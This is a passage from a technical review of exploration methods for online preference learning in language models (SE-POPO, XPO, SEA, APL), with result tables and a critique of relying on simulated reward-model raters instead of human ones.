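### Experiments with SE-POPO

Chen and colleagues did not test the exact objective, because it requires new responses from the language model during each update. They dropped part of the bonus, leaving the average of Φ(−β log(π(y′)/π₀(y′))) over the sampler's responses y′. Like XPO's bonus, this lowers the probability of the comparator's responses, but it cannot exceed 1, so it stops rewarding further decreases once the probability is low enough. They prove that the simplified version has nearly the same bound when β is small.

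They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with another reward model as the rater:

| Method | Win rate on similar prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 score, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 |

The two win rates come from the same reward model that labeled the training data, while the last column comes from a different judge. Chen and colleagues describe the improvements as large, but the win rates differ by only about one percentage point. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are bigger. Models trained with XPO and SE-POPO also produced slightly longer responses, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus.

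In a separate test, drawing both responses from the current model gave a win rate of 91.2% after three rounds, compared with 89.4% when one response came from the reference model. This fits the theory that weak comparators limit learning. The average rewards printed for the third round show the opposite, but two of the values appear to be swapped, since the text and the main results both favour drawing from the current model.

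### Sampling and optimism on the same task

Liu and colleagues compared SEA with XPO, using DPO to train both and keeping the Pythia models, summarisation data and simulated rater the same. SEA had higher win rates at all three model sizes. XPO did slightly better than passive online DPO with the smallest model but worse with the two larger ones.

This is useful evidence about two complete systems, but it does not isolate the effect of sampling. SEA uses an ensemble reward model, selects from several candidates and trains on artificial labels, while XPO does none of these. Liu and colleagues also used SEA's rule for annotators, which samples the first response but chooses the second by uncertainty. A cleaner test would keep SEA's ensemble, candidates and training, but replace the randomly chosen network with an optimistic score, such as the ensemble's average prediction plus a multiple of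 the spread.

XPO's result also depended on the rater. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the rater, SEA still did best, and XPO ended up ahead of passive training. Active Preference Learning (APL), which selects pairs using DPO's implied rewards, learned quickly at first but ended up behind passive training.

The other experiments do not settle the question. Neither Dwaracherla and colleagues nor Asghari and colleagues include an optimistic baseline. Asghari and colleagues report that the methods they tried without a separate reward model were not competitive with their online method. This could be evidence against adding bonuses to DPO, but they do not test XPO, VPO or SELM. Chen and colleagues compare two optimistic methods with passive DPO but do not include posterior sampling.

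### Simulated raters and human ones

All of these comparisons used simulated preferences during training:

| Work | Language model | Source of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Nano, not updated | Reward model built on Gemini Pro |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | Reward model, or GPT-4o-mini in a further test |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Reward model built on Llama 3 |
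| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma, 9 billion parameters | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro |

Simulators, not people, answered the questions that the algorithms chose, though some of the simulators were based on human data. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator agreed with about 75% of human choices in held-out data. Its answers and those of Asghari and colleagues' simulator followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the learner's reward model was built on the same model. Real raters may have inconsistent preferences or disagree in ways that one reward function cannot capture.

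Active exploration may make these differences more important because it favors unusual responses, where a reward model trained on ordinary ones is most likely to be wrong. If the simulator overrates some of these responses, the learner will find them sooner, and its score will rise when the same simulator is used for evaluation. The savings in queries are therefore good evidence that these methods learn a fixed reward model efficiently, but weaker evidence about how many human answers they would save.
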